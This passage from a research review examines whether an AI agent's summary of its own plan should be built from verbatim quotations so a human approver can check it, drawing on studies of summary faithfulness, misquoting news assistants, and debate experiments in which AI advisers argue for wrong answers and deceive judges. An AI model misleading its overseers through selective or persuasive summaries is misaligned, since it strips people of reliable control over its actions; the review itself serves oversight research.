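| 3 | 57.6 | 75.7% | 92.3 | 93.7% |
| 4 | 60.6 | 71.1% | 91.3 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 62.4 | 67.4% | 90.2 | 88.3% |

For ordinary summaries, the MiniCheck support score improves with length, but the share of summaries in which another checker, FaithLens, accepts every sentence falls. Both results can be right. If errors in different sentences were independent, an 81.0% chance that two sentences are both supported would imply about 90% per sentence, and a 67.4% chance for five would imply about 92%. Each sentence in the longer summary would be slightly more likely to be supported, but there would be more sentences that could contain an error. For someone approving a plan, even one unsupported step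 may matter, so the share of summaries without any error is the more useful figure.

PRIMERA may not have written to these limits. Wang and colleagues may instead have cut one finished summary after the second, third, fourth and fifth sentence. They don't say so, but it would explain why only 66% of PRIMERA's ordinary summaries reached five sentences. If they did cut the summaries this way, the rising support score would mean that PRIMERA's opening sentences were its least supported. On CNN/DailyMail, length made little difference. The support score of BART's ordinary summaries stayed at about 95, and the share with every sentence supported fell from 99.5% to 98.1%.

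Selection raised the MiniCheck score at every length, but this was bound to happen because MiniCheck helped choose the sentences. AlignScore, which was not used in the selection, also rose, from 42 to 79 at two sentences. Both scores measure how well a summary is supported, so they don't detect missing content. The closest measure of that in the paper is word overlap with the human editors' summaries. Overlap rose with length for both kinds of summary, but it was lower for the selected ones at every limit.

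Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) make the strongest claim that a length limit reduces errors, in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*. Models summarized 100 Arabic texts, first without a length limit and then in at most 50 words, and five models judged whether each summary was accurate. The share of "inaccurate" verdicts fell by 30%, from 7.20% to 5.04%. Alotaibi and colleagues call the limit a simple fix that needs no retraining.

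Their tables give reason to doubt it. On summaries from the five summarizers that took part in both tests, one judge, Llama-70B, went from 67 "inaccurate" verdicts to 11, while the other four judges gave a combined 115 each time. The whole improvement therefore comes from one judge, which may have marked the longer summaries inaccurate for some reason other than unsupported content. The significance test also treats the five judges' verdicts on the same summary as independent.

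Alotaibi and colleagues concede that a shorter summary has fewer places for errors, but argue that this can't be the whole explanation because Jais-70B did worse under the limit. But Jais-70B wrote no summaries under the limit. The figures they cite, 15.67% and 18.2%, are how often it rejected summaries as a judge.

Alotaibi and colleagues also measured how much content the summaries kept, as the share of an article's claims that the summary supports, but did not report it separately for summaries with and without a length limit. The scores depended heavily on the judge, averaging 0.14 with GPT-4o and 0.80 with ALLaM, a model built for Arabic. The summaries ALLaM wrote averaged 0.47, but the paper cites the 0.80 average ALLaM gave as a judge as a sign that a faithful model can keep the essential information under a length limit.

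None of these three tests measures how much more a reader loses as the summary gets shorter. Missing content can also lead to unsupported claims when the shortened text is used. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) examined methods that shorten a text before a model reads it, and all of them made the model hallucinate more. Some errors occurred because shortening had changed the meaning, and others because it had removed information. People may also fill gaps in a short summary with guesses, but the study tested only models.

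### How much a quoting summary can hold

Copying limits compression because a quotation takes up as many words in the summary as it does in the source. If the summary quotes no passage twice, then:

- share of the source quoted = copy coverage / compression

At a compression of 40, even a summary made entirely of quotations can reproduce only 2.5% of its source. Real quoting summaries also need some words of their own. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), which compared quoted and reworded answers to questions, 82% of the words in the quoted answers were quoted, in quotes averaging 14.5 words. At those rates, a 250-word summary of a 10,000-word plan would contain:

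- quoted words: 0.82 × 250 = 205
- quotes: 205 / 14.5 ≈ 14
- share of the plan quoted: 205 / 10,000 ≈ 2%

The 82% is probably an overestimate, since GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each answer and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words.

The remaining 45 words would have to account for the other 98% of the plan. If the plan repeats the same procedure for 40 customer tables, a summary that rewords can replace thousands of words with "The agent will do the same for the other 39 tables." A summary restricted to quotation can do that only if the plan already contains such a sentence. Otherwise it has to leave out most of the tables, though it would still be perfectly faithful.

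Shorter quotes would let the summary mention more steps. The same 205 words could hold 41 five-word quotes, but five words leave little room for a step's conditions, and copied fragments can mislead out of context. Human writers working to tight limits seldom copy whole sentences. Lebanoff and colleagues found that only 1.4% of the sentences in the CNN/DailyMail human summaries were verbatim copies, while 61% were shortened versions of a single source sentence.

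A longer summary could quote more of the 10,000-word plan. But to quote a tenth of it, with quotations still making up 82% of the summary, the summary would need about 1,220 words, nearly five times as many as before.

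## Errors in summaries made only of copied text

Researchers often treat copied text as faithful without checking it, as Durmus and colleagues did with verbatim sentences. A copied sentence is usually faithful when read on its own, but a summary made of copied sentences can put together sentences that were apart in the source, and readers use each one to interpret the next. Suppose a plan reads, "Back up the production database. Create a test copy. Delete it when the tests finish." Someone who read a summary containing only the first and last sentences would conclude that the agent is going to delete the production database or its backup.

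### Five ways for copied text to mislead

In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often summaries made only of copied text contain errors. They collected 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 extractive systems for each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The systems copied either whole sentences or smaller units, roughly clauses, and every summary kept them in the article's order.

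Four annotators, two of whom were among the paper's authors, spent about three months labelling the summaries. Two annotators judged each summary separately, then settled their disagreements on four of the five kinds of problem. The fifth kind, a catch-all for other misleading summaries, is more subjective, so a summary was counted under it only if both annotators marked it. At least one annotator marked 149 summaries, but both marked only 79.

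They found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%. Some summaries had several, so the counts below add up to more than 484.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected | Does the source support the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different than it did in the source | 63 (3.9%) | No |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word refers to nothing in the summary, or could refer to several things | 247 (15.4%) | Yes, formally |
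| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or clause attaches to the wrong neighbour | 18 (1.1%) | No |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or clause lacks the neighbour it needs | 171 (10.7%) | Yes, formally |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a false impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) | Yes, formally |

One article reports that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top, but that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind. The next sentence begins "That's why" and says that a team from the Indian army plans to collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army but left out the part about the trash. In its summary, "That's why" refers to the failed climbs, so the army seems to be cleaning the mountain because climbers don't reach the summit. This error is called incorrect coreference.

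Another system's summary opens with "That's why" but never gives the reason, so the coreference is incomplete. It then puts "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which is an incorrect discourse link because, according to the article, they died trying to climb the peak. A third system's summary begins "But they do leave their trash" with nothing before it for "but" to contrast with, so the discourse is incomplete.

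Zhang and colleagues illustrate the catch-all category with a summary of a story about a steak-eating contest. Both annotators thought the summary could make readers believe that football players and professional wrestlers had won the contest and eaten 13 pounds of steak.

An incomplete reference in an extract can mislead readers, because they have to guess what it refers to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a source that reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." Readers of the extract "He eats an apple" will get the wrong fact if they take "he" to mean Jack instead of John.

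### Which systems made the most errors

The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article. Those sentences were written to follow one another, so their pronouns and linking words usually still make sense. The two systems with the most problems were "oracles", which pick the passages that share the most words with the human-written summary. Such passages often come from the middle of an article, far from the sentences that introduce the people and events they mention. The oracle that copied clauses instead of sentences also made the most incorrect discourse links.

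One unbroken passage is safest to quote, but it rarely covers the whole source. Choosing passages for their content, or shortening them to fit more in, makes them more likely to combine badly. The study may understate the risk for systems that rearrange what they quote, as in the reordered answers of Long and colleagues, because all of its summaries kept the article's order.

The results come from news stories. Zhang and colleagues also examined 23 oracle summaries of biomedical papers and found nine problems, five of them incomplete coreferences. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests the errors aren't limited to news.

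### Comparison with reworded summaries

Zhang and colleagues compare their 30.3% figure for extractive summaries with two earlier findings about abstractive summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Cao and colleagues (2018) found that the source did not support about 30% of the abstractive summaries, and about 42% were unfaithful in the FRANK benchmark (2021). Zhang and colleagues conclude that extractive summaries have fewer problems, but the 30.3% and 30% figures don't show this because the two studies counted different things.

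Cao and colleagues counted only summaries that the source did not support. By that standard, only the incorrect coreferences and incorrect discourse links are errors, and they affect at most 81 of the 1,600 extractive summaries:

- (63 + 18) / 1,600 = 5.1%

FRANK also counted errors of coreference and discourse, so it allows a broader comparison. Leaving out the 79 summaries in the catch-all category, which has no counterpart in FRANK as Zhang and colleagues describe it, gives:

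- (484 − 79) / 1,600 = 25.3%

On these figures, copying reduced the share of summaries with unsupported content from about 30% to 5%, and the share with any of the broader set of problems from about 42% to 25%. Both comparisons are rough because different people labelled the summaries under different instructions, and because the extractive rate includes two oracle systems, which are unusable in practice because they need a human summary as input.

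The abstractive systems in these comparisons are also old. Wan and colleagues' crowd workers found a factual error in only 2% of ordinary BART summaries from the same collection, compared with the 5.1% above. That doesn't prove that BART was more faithful than the extractive systems, because BART copies heavily on this collection and crowd workers may miss a misplaced "that" which trained annotators would catch. A proper test would have the same annotators apply all five categories to both kinds of summary. Zhang and colleagues point out that all five problems can also occur in reworded summaries, where researchers have studied them less. Reworded summaries might have fewer incomplete coreferences, since a writer who can change words can replace "he" with a name.

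### Why automatic checks miss these errors

Zhang and colleagues ran five existing metrics on the 1,600 summaries and compared each summary's scores with the number of problem types, from 0 to 5, that annotators had found in it. A useful metric would have a clearly positive correlation with that number.

| Metric | How it works | Correlation with problems found |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs shared with a human summary | −0.04 |
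| DAE | Checks each grammatical link against the source | 0.05 |
| FactCC | Classifies sentences as consistent with the source or not | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | Generates questions and compares the answers | 0.17 |
| BERTScore precision | Matches each word to the most similar word in the source | 0.37 |
| ExtEval | Zhang and colleagues' own detector | 0.54 |

FactCC and DAE do badly because they check sentences or grammatical links one at a time, and each copied sentence agrees with the source. BERTScore probably does better because it represents a word partly by the words around it, so a copied word in new surroundings no longer matches its original exactly.

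ExtEval adds up the results of four checks. Two of them run SpanBERT, a model that groups expressions referring to the same thing, on both the article and the summary. If an expression belongs to a different group in each, ExtEval reports an incorrect coreference. If a group in the summary begins with a pronoun or a phrase like "the man", and the article had introduced that person earlier, it reports an incomplete coreference. The third check looks for linking words and clauses whose neighbouring text is missing from the summary. The fourth compares the average sentiment of the summary with that of the article, as a crude test for misleading selection.

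ExtEval works best on the milder problems. Its correlations are 0.61 for incomplete discourse, which it detects by checking for missing neighbours, and 0.48 for incomplete coreference. They are only 0.25 for incorrect coreference, 0.20 for incorrect discourse and 0.14 for misleading information, the problems most likely to give a reader a false belief. ExtEval was right in 28 of the 32 cases where it reported an incorrect coreference, but it missed more than half of those that annotators had marked.

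Even these results may overstate how well ExtEval works. To help the annotators, Zhang and colleagues colored the expressions that SpanBERT had grouped together, and warned them that the model made mistakes. If annotators sometimes followed the colors anyway, their labels are biased towards SpanBERT, which ExtEval also uses.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the 28 incorrect coreferences automatically by replacing each misleading expression with the one the article used first. This worked in 16 cases. The repaired sentences are no longer verbatim, but they are more faithful than the exact quotations.

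### Altered and invented quotations in AI assistants

The systems that Zhang and colleagues tested used a program to copy text from the article, so they couldn't misquote it. A language model writes out quotations itself and can get them wrong.

In February 2025, the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article.

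The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. They used the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with it, meaning that the words did not match the cited source or the assistant named the wrong speaker. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. It ranged from 2% to 25% across broadcasters, though each judged only about 120 answers, and only some of those contained quotations.

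The 13% and 12% figures aren't comparable because the BBC's is a share of quotations, while the EBU's is a share of answers, which may each contain several quotations. If every answer had two quotations and errors were independent, a 13% error rate per quotation would affect about 24% of answers (1 − 0.87²). The EBU's lower figure may not mean that quotations improved, because the EBU counted only significant problems. In the BBC's own results from both rounds, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems, a category that includes quotation errors, fell from 31% to 25%, though ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

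Despite its low rate, Copilot left out necessary context most often, with significant problems of this kind in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for the other three. It also quoted in only 28% of its answers, compared with 39% to 46% for the others, and a Swedish broadcaster in the study noted that Copilot's answers were the shortest.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists four ways of getting a quotation wrong: inventing it, altering it, attributing it misleadingly, and failing to mark clearly what is a quotation. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented statements by a trade union and the city council. It also changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. That change hardly affects the meaning, but in an answer about Türkiye, Perplexity changed the meaning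 of a statement by quoting it as saying that the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet", when the original wording was that they "are not up for negotiation".

Later studies don't show whether quotations have become more accurate. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* ("How artificial intelligence distorts the news"), describes a Polish replication that gave similar overall results. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports on a May 2026 study by the start-up Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI's own model graded the answers, and the study covered facts and sources, not quotations. The EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat their research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*,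 but they don't appear to have published another round yet.

### What a string match can catch

A string match, which searches the source for the exact words of a quotation, would have caught all of Perplexity's errors above, including the harmless one, if it had searched the right document. With news, the right document isn't always known, because the assistants often cited a page that did not support the claim, or cited no page. A summary of a plan has only one source, so this problem doesn't arise.

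A string match doesn't show whether a quotation keeps its meaning in its new context. ChatGPT, for example, attributed the description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Ukraine's president, although the cited article correctly attributed it to the economy minister. A string match would pass this error because the quoted words are in the source. Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute with lines from a satirical radio segment, which it presented as reporting. It slightly misquoted them, but an exact copy would have been just as misleading.

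Leaving out one sentence between two quotations can have the same effect. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. That is about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT paraphrased, but a summary could give the same false impression by quoting the source's sentence about the 219 events and then the words about the 25. A string match would miss this error and all five of Zhang and colleagues' problems, since all 1,600 of their summaries were exact copies.

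### Whether current models can extract the right text

A model that quotes has to choose the right text as well as copy it exactly. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested how well several models from 2026 choose. Their benchmark has 20 search queries about language-processing research, each paired with five passages from published papers. Annotators marked the words that answered the query in 47 of the 100 passages and judged the other 53 irrelevant. The models had to return the relevant text verbatim, or nothing if a passage contained none.

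In the table, precision is the share of extracted words that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the model extracted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4% | 56.0% | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, prompt for longer extracts | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 |
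| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompt for longer extracts | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7 |
| Nemotron 120B, default prompt | 34.1% | 50.9% | 40.9 |
| Recski and colleagues' classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 |

More than half of the words that each language model extracted were ones the annotators had not marked, partly because the models often quoted from irrelevant passages. With the prompt for longer extracts, Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35 of the 100 passages, so it must have quoted from at least 18 of the 53 irrelevant ones. One query was about the number of downsampled training examples in research on detecting hate speech. A retrieved passage described a hate speech dataset in detail but did not mention downsampling, and four of the extractors returned parts of it anyway. A reader would naturally take the figures in those extracts as the answer. Recski and colleagues call their approach "hallucination-free".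 It does not invent words, but a reader may still draw a false conclusion from the words it copies.

Recski and colleagues' own classifier, which has 150 million parameters, marks words in the passage, and a program returns the marked stretches, so it cannot misquote. It also more often returned nothing, doing so for 60 of the 100 passages. Its lead over GLM-5 is less certain than the table suggests, because they report choosing its cut-off from results on the same 100 passages, and five points is a small lead on 20 queries.

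The scores also depend on the annotators, who were the paper's authors and did not measure how well they agreed. Deciding what to extract was hard even for them. For the same query, they marked 92 of about 4,700 characters in one passage and 1,447 of 1,902 in another. A model that picked different but defensible sentences would score badly, so an F1 below 50 doesn't mean half of its quotations were useless. Choosing text to answer a query is also a narrower task than choosing text to summarize a document.

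The benchmark measures which words a model chose, not how often it miscopied them, and it includes none of the strongest commercial models. The broadcasters' figures cover miscopying, but they date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the assistants were answering ordinary questions without instructions to quote exactly. The error rate for current models told to quote exactly would be easy to measure, since a string match could count the errors automatically.

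## Studies of readers checking quoted and paraphrased answers

A string match can show that a quotation is exact, but a person still has to decide whether it supports the answer and whether the source contains anything else that matters. Researchers have timed people doing this and counted their mistakes, mostly with answers to questions rather than summaries.

### Five levels of rewording

The most detailed comparison is in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, which also supplied the earlier figures for how much a quoting summary can hold. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin define five kinds of answer by how far each may depart from the passages it cites:

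- Extractive: a list of passages of about 1,000 characters each, much like a page of search results.
- Quoted: exact quotations joined by as few other words as possible.
- Paraphrased: new wording that carries the same information as the quotations.
- Entailed: new wording that adds nothing to the quotations but may leave things out or draw a conclusion from them.
- Abstractive: new wording that may also include claims with no citation.

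Paraphrased and entailed answers both use new words, but only entailed answers may shorten. The comparison therefore separates rewording from shortening.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from a set of passages, then rewrote each one in paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. The four versions share the same quotations, so differences between them come mainly from the rewriting. Worledge and colleagues also tested two systems that can look for citations after writing the answer. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex service searched for supporting passages. The other was the public version of Gemini in August and September 2024.

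The seven systems answered 480 questions from four sets: real Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and patients' questions about their health. Thirty-one Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers for fluency and perceived utility on a scale from 1 to 3. They also checked whether the citations supported the claims in the answers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. Citation coverage, which is unrelated to copy coverage, is the share of sentences whose citations support every claim.

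Worledge and colleagues timed how long each worker took to judge a sentence's coverage. To account for differences in reading speed, they divided each worker's times by that worker's average for quoted answers. No worker checked citations for the same question in two forms.

The table below uses their counts of sentences that failed the coverage test. Its percentages differ slightly from the averages in the paper, where Gemini's is 15.0%.

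| Answer | Average words | Sentences with no citation | Sentences whose citations fall short | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 6.6% | 3.1% | 90.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 3.3% | 8.0% | 88.7% |
| Entailed | 33 | 3.0% | 11.9% | 85.2% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 10.0% | 13.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 38.3% | 18.3% | 43.5% |
| Gemini | 48 | 69.7% | 13.5% | 16.8% |

Worledge and colleagues report that coverage fell by as much as 50% as answers became more abstractive, from a list of passages to GPT-4 with Vertex. Among answers built from the same quotations, coverage fell only from 90% to 85% when the model could reword and shorten them but not add claims. Most of the 50% drop therefore comes from adding claims and looking for citations afterwards, not from rewording.

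Quoted and entailed answers also failed in different ways. Failing sentences in quoted answers usually had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. Those in entailed answers usually had a citation that supported only part of the sentence, which a reader can discover only by reading the source. Failures that require reading the source to detect affected about 3% of sentences in quoted answers and 12% in entailed ones.

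Citation precision was 95% to 100% in the systems that chose their quotations before writing, and lower in the other two. In a sample of 1,383 citations from quoted answers, three were imprecise, and in each case the answer took a quotation out of context. One answer stated that in India the "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", quoting an exam question that asked students whether the statement was correct.

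Workers found answers more fluent and more useful as the answers moved away from quotation. Worledge and colleagues put the rise in perceived utility at "as much as 200%" in their abstract and over 200% in the body of the paper. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average rating can rise by at most 200%, from the lowest score to the highest. The percentage may instead refer to something like the share of answers with the top rating, so the size of the gain is unclear.

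### How long checking takes

Workers took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one with the same information. Sentences by GPT-4 with Vertex took three times as long to check as quoted ones. Worledge and colleagues explain that someone checking a quotation only has to make sure it isn't out of context, while someone checking a paraphrase must also compare its meaning with the source.

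The pattern was the same among sentences that the citations fully supported, so errors don't explain the extra time. The number of citations explains some of it. Cited sentences averaged 1.2 citations in quoted answers, 1.9 in entailed answers and 3.1 in answers by GPT-4 with Vertex. But Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than quoted ones.

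These times are per sentence, and entailed answers have fewer sentences. Workers evaluated equal numbers of each type, with 1,381 sentences in the quoted answers and 776 in the entailed ones. Entailed answers would therefore take longer to check in full only if each sentence took more than 1.78 times as long on average (1,381 / 776). Quoting has the clearest advantage for a reader who checks one or two doubtful sentences. For someone who must check everything, such as a person approving a plan, the advantage may be small or absent, though entailed answers save time partly because they contain less information to check.

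### Where quoted answers serve readers badly

One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer used four quotations to identify one director as Argentine and the other as British, but it did not answer the question. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities. Among the quoted answers to questions of this type that did not get the top utility rating, 52.5% gave the facts without the conclusion. Reading a plan can require the same kind of inference, for example when two steps several pages apart together leave a database without a backup and no sentence mentions it.

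Another question asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer combined nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger and putting a drop of blood on a test strip. Worledge and colleagues use the much shorter entailed answer, which tells the patient to check as often as their doctor recommends, to show the value of concision. But the entailed answer left out the statement that patients may need to check "throughout the day", which was the closest the quoted answer came to giving a frequency for ordinary testing. No citation test would detect this omission.

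For both sets of questions, paraphrased answers were about as useful as quoted ones, while entailed answers were more useful. Readers benefited from shorter answers and stated conclusions rather than from new wording. New wording did help with the explanations for third-graders, where quoted answers used terms such as "bicameral" and "synodical".

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones might reword with fewer partly supported sentences. The study covers short answers, not summaries of long documents. Workers may not have known a subject well enough to notice a wrong answer, so perceived utility may partly measure how convincing an answer sounds. Worledge and colleagues tested whether citations were accurate, but not whether they helped anyone spot a false claim.

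### Whether readers check, and what they catch

Those workers were paid to check every cited sentence they received, but ordinary users seldom check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that, for each of several chat assistants, users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high even with assistants whose references were less accurate.

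In the experiment described in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked a website their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were taken at random from earlier questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked a citation reported less trust, either because they already doubted the answer or because of what they found. Both studies concern citations rather than quotations in the text. Quotations save readers a click, but they might also make an answer look better supported than it is.

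*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of verbatim evidence. The team recruited 162 people online and showed each 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it mainly found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, with plausible errors that the team had asked a model to write. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search matched most closely to the answer. A third saw an explanation by a language model instructed to justify the answer.

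Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but it hides a large difference in the kind of mistake they made. If a is the share of correct answers that readers accept and b the share of wrong ones, then:

- acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3b
- accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)
- so b = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, which treats the share of wrong answers as exactly 30%.

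| What readers saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three verbatim paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

In this experiment, readers given verbatim paragraphs caught about twice as many wrong answers as readers given an explanation in the model's own words. Yet readers with the explanation trusted the AI most, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for readers with the paragraphs and 4.1 for readers with the full article. Readers with the paragraphs worked faster than readers with the full article but did not trust the AI significantly more.

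Some features of the experiment probably favored the paragraphs. A search program chose them, so the AI whose answers were under review could not pick evidence that favored its own answers. Some errors were easy to see, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. The explanations may have been unusually persuasive, because participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the model had instructions to defend it. When the answer was a list or a summary instead of a single fact, readers with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over readers with paragraphs was not statistically significant. Irons and colleagues dropped articles for which participants had apparently not looked at the evidence, so the results describe people who do look at it.

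### Judges with quotations from a text they can't read

Research on AI oversight tests readers in a harder setting. A judge has to choose between two answers to a question about a story, using arguments and quotations from advisers who have read it, at least one of whom may be arguing for the wrong answer. Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories that judges are unlikely to know.

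In an early version, judges could skim the story, and the researchers varied whether they also saw quotations. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 freelance writers argue for right and wrong answers and pick one to three supporting quotations for each. Mechanical Turk workers then had 90 seconds to choose, with the quotations for both answers in front of them. Clicking on a quotation showed it in its place in the story. The results come in three groups, according to how the team had selected the wrong answer:

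| How the team selected the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled readers short of time | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Seemed most plausible to readers of the full text | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Met both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every group, and adding the writers' arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Workers who saw quotations also finished sooner, in a median of 54 seconds compared with 69 for those who saw only the story. But each additional quotation for an answer made workers about 3 points more likely to choose it, or 4 points when they also saw the arguments. Some of this may be sound judgement, if better answers had more evidence, but an adviser could also exploit the tendency by quoting more.

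Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People performed about equally well with and without the arguments.

In later experiments, judges could not read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Many of the human advisers were from a university debate team. A program highlighted exact quotations so that judges knew they were genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as advisers. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and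 judges were told to trust only verified ones. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people | People | about 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 | People | about 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
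| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who saw only arguments and quotations from two opposing advisers answered correctly 88% of the time. In an earlier study, readers with the full text scored 89% on a somewhat harder set of questions.

Single advisers and debaters could both use verified quotations, so quoting can't explain the difference between those two columns. In the experiment with human advisers, single advisers revealed 402 characters of new quotation per round, more than the 362 from both debaters together, and their judges saw 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates. Even so, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge never got the key evidence out of the adviser.

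A person who reads only an agent's summary of its own plan is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser. GPT-4's results as a single adviser offer little reassurance, because it argued badly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues found that making single advisers more persuasive made judges less accurate, while making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

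Khan and colleagues also compared advisers who could use quotations alone, arguments alone, or both, but only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With either one adviser or two, accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Advisers on the wrong side could lie more easily when they didn't have to quote. The main experiments used both because that was more natural for human judges, so the researchers did not test whether people would also do best with quotations alone. When human judges chose wrongly in a debate, it was usually because the adviser on the right side had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations.

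The benefit of debate may depend on this kind of hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) repeated the comparison with language models as judges and added mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat a randomly assigned single adviser on every task. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the advisers could quote, and gave mixed results elsewhere. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a related objection from 2024 that experiments are a limited test of debate when only the advisers have the text and can show verified quotations.

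People can also do badly with a single adviser on tasks other than reading comprehension. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it before and after hearing from AI advisers. A debate between advisers raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. When the single adviser argued against their existing beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

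## Requiring a plan summary to quote the plan

In the debate experiments, software showed judges which quotations were genuine. Software could check an AI agent's summary of its own plan in the same way. A quotation rule would require the summary to consist of verbatim passages from the plan, or to attach such a passage to every claim, and the software would reject any quotation it couldn't find in the plan.

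The design has five steps:

1. The agent writes a plan, which may run to thousands of words, and the software saves a copy that the agent can't edit afterwards.
2. A summarizer, which may be the same model or a different one, selects passages and writes the summary.
3. The software searches the saved plan for each quotation. If one doesn't match, the summarizer has to try again.
4. A person reads the summary, perhaps with a link from each quotation to its place in the plan, and approves or rejects the plan.
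5. The agent carries out the plan.

Only the search for matching text is automatic and exact. The rule does not directly control which passages the summarizer selects or whether the agent later follows its plan.

### What counts as a match

An exact-character search would reject a quotation that differed from the source only in a curly apostrophe. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer questions about clinical guidelines and quote the guidelines in support. The researchers accepted quotations that matched exactly, differed only in details such as capital letters or symbols, or had an ellipsis in the middle.

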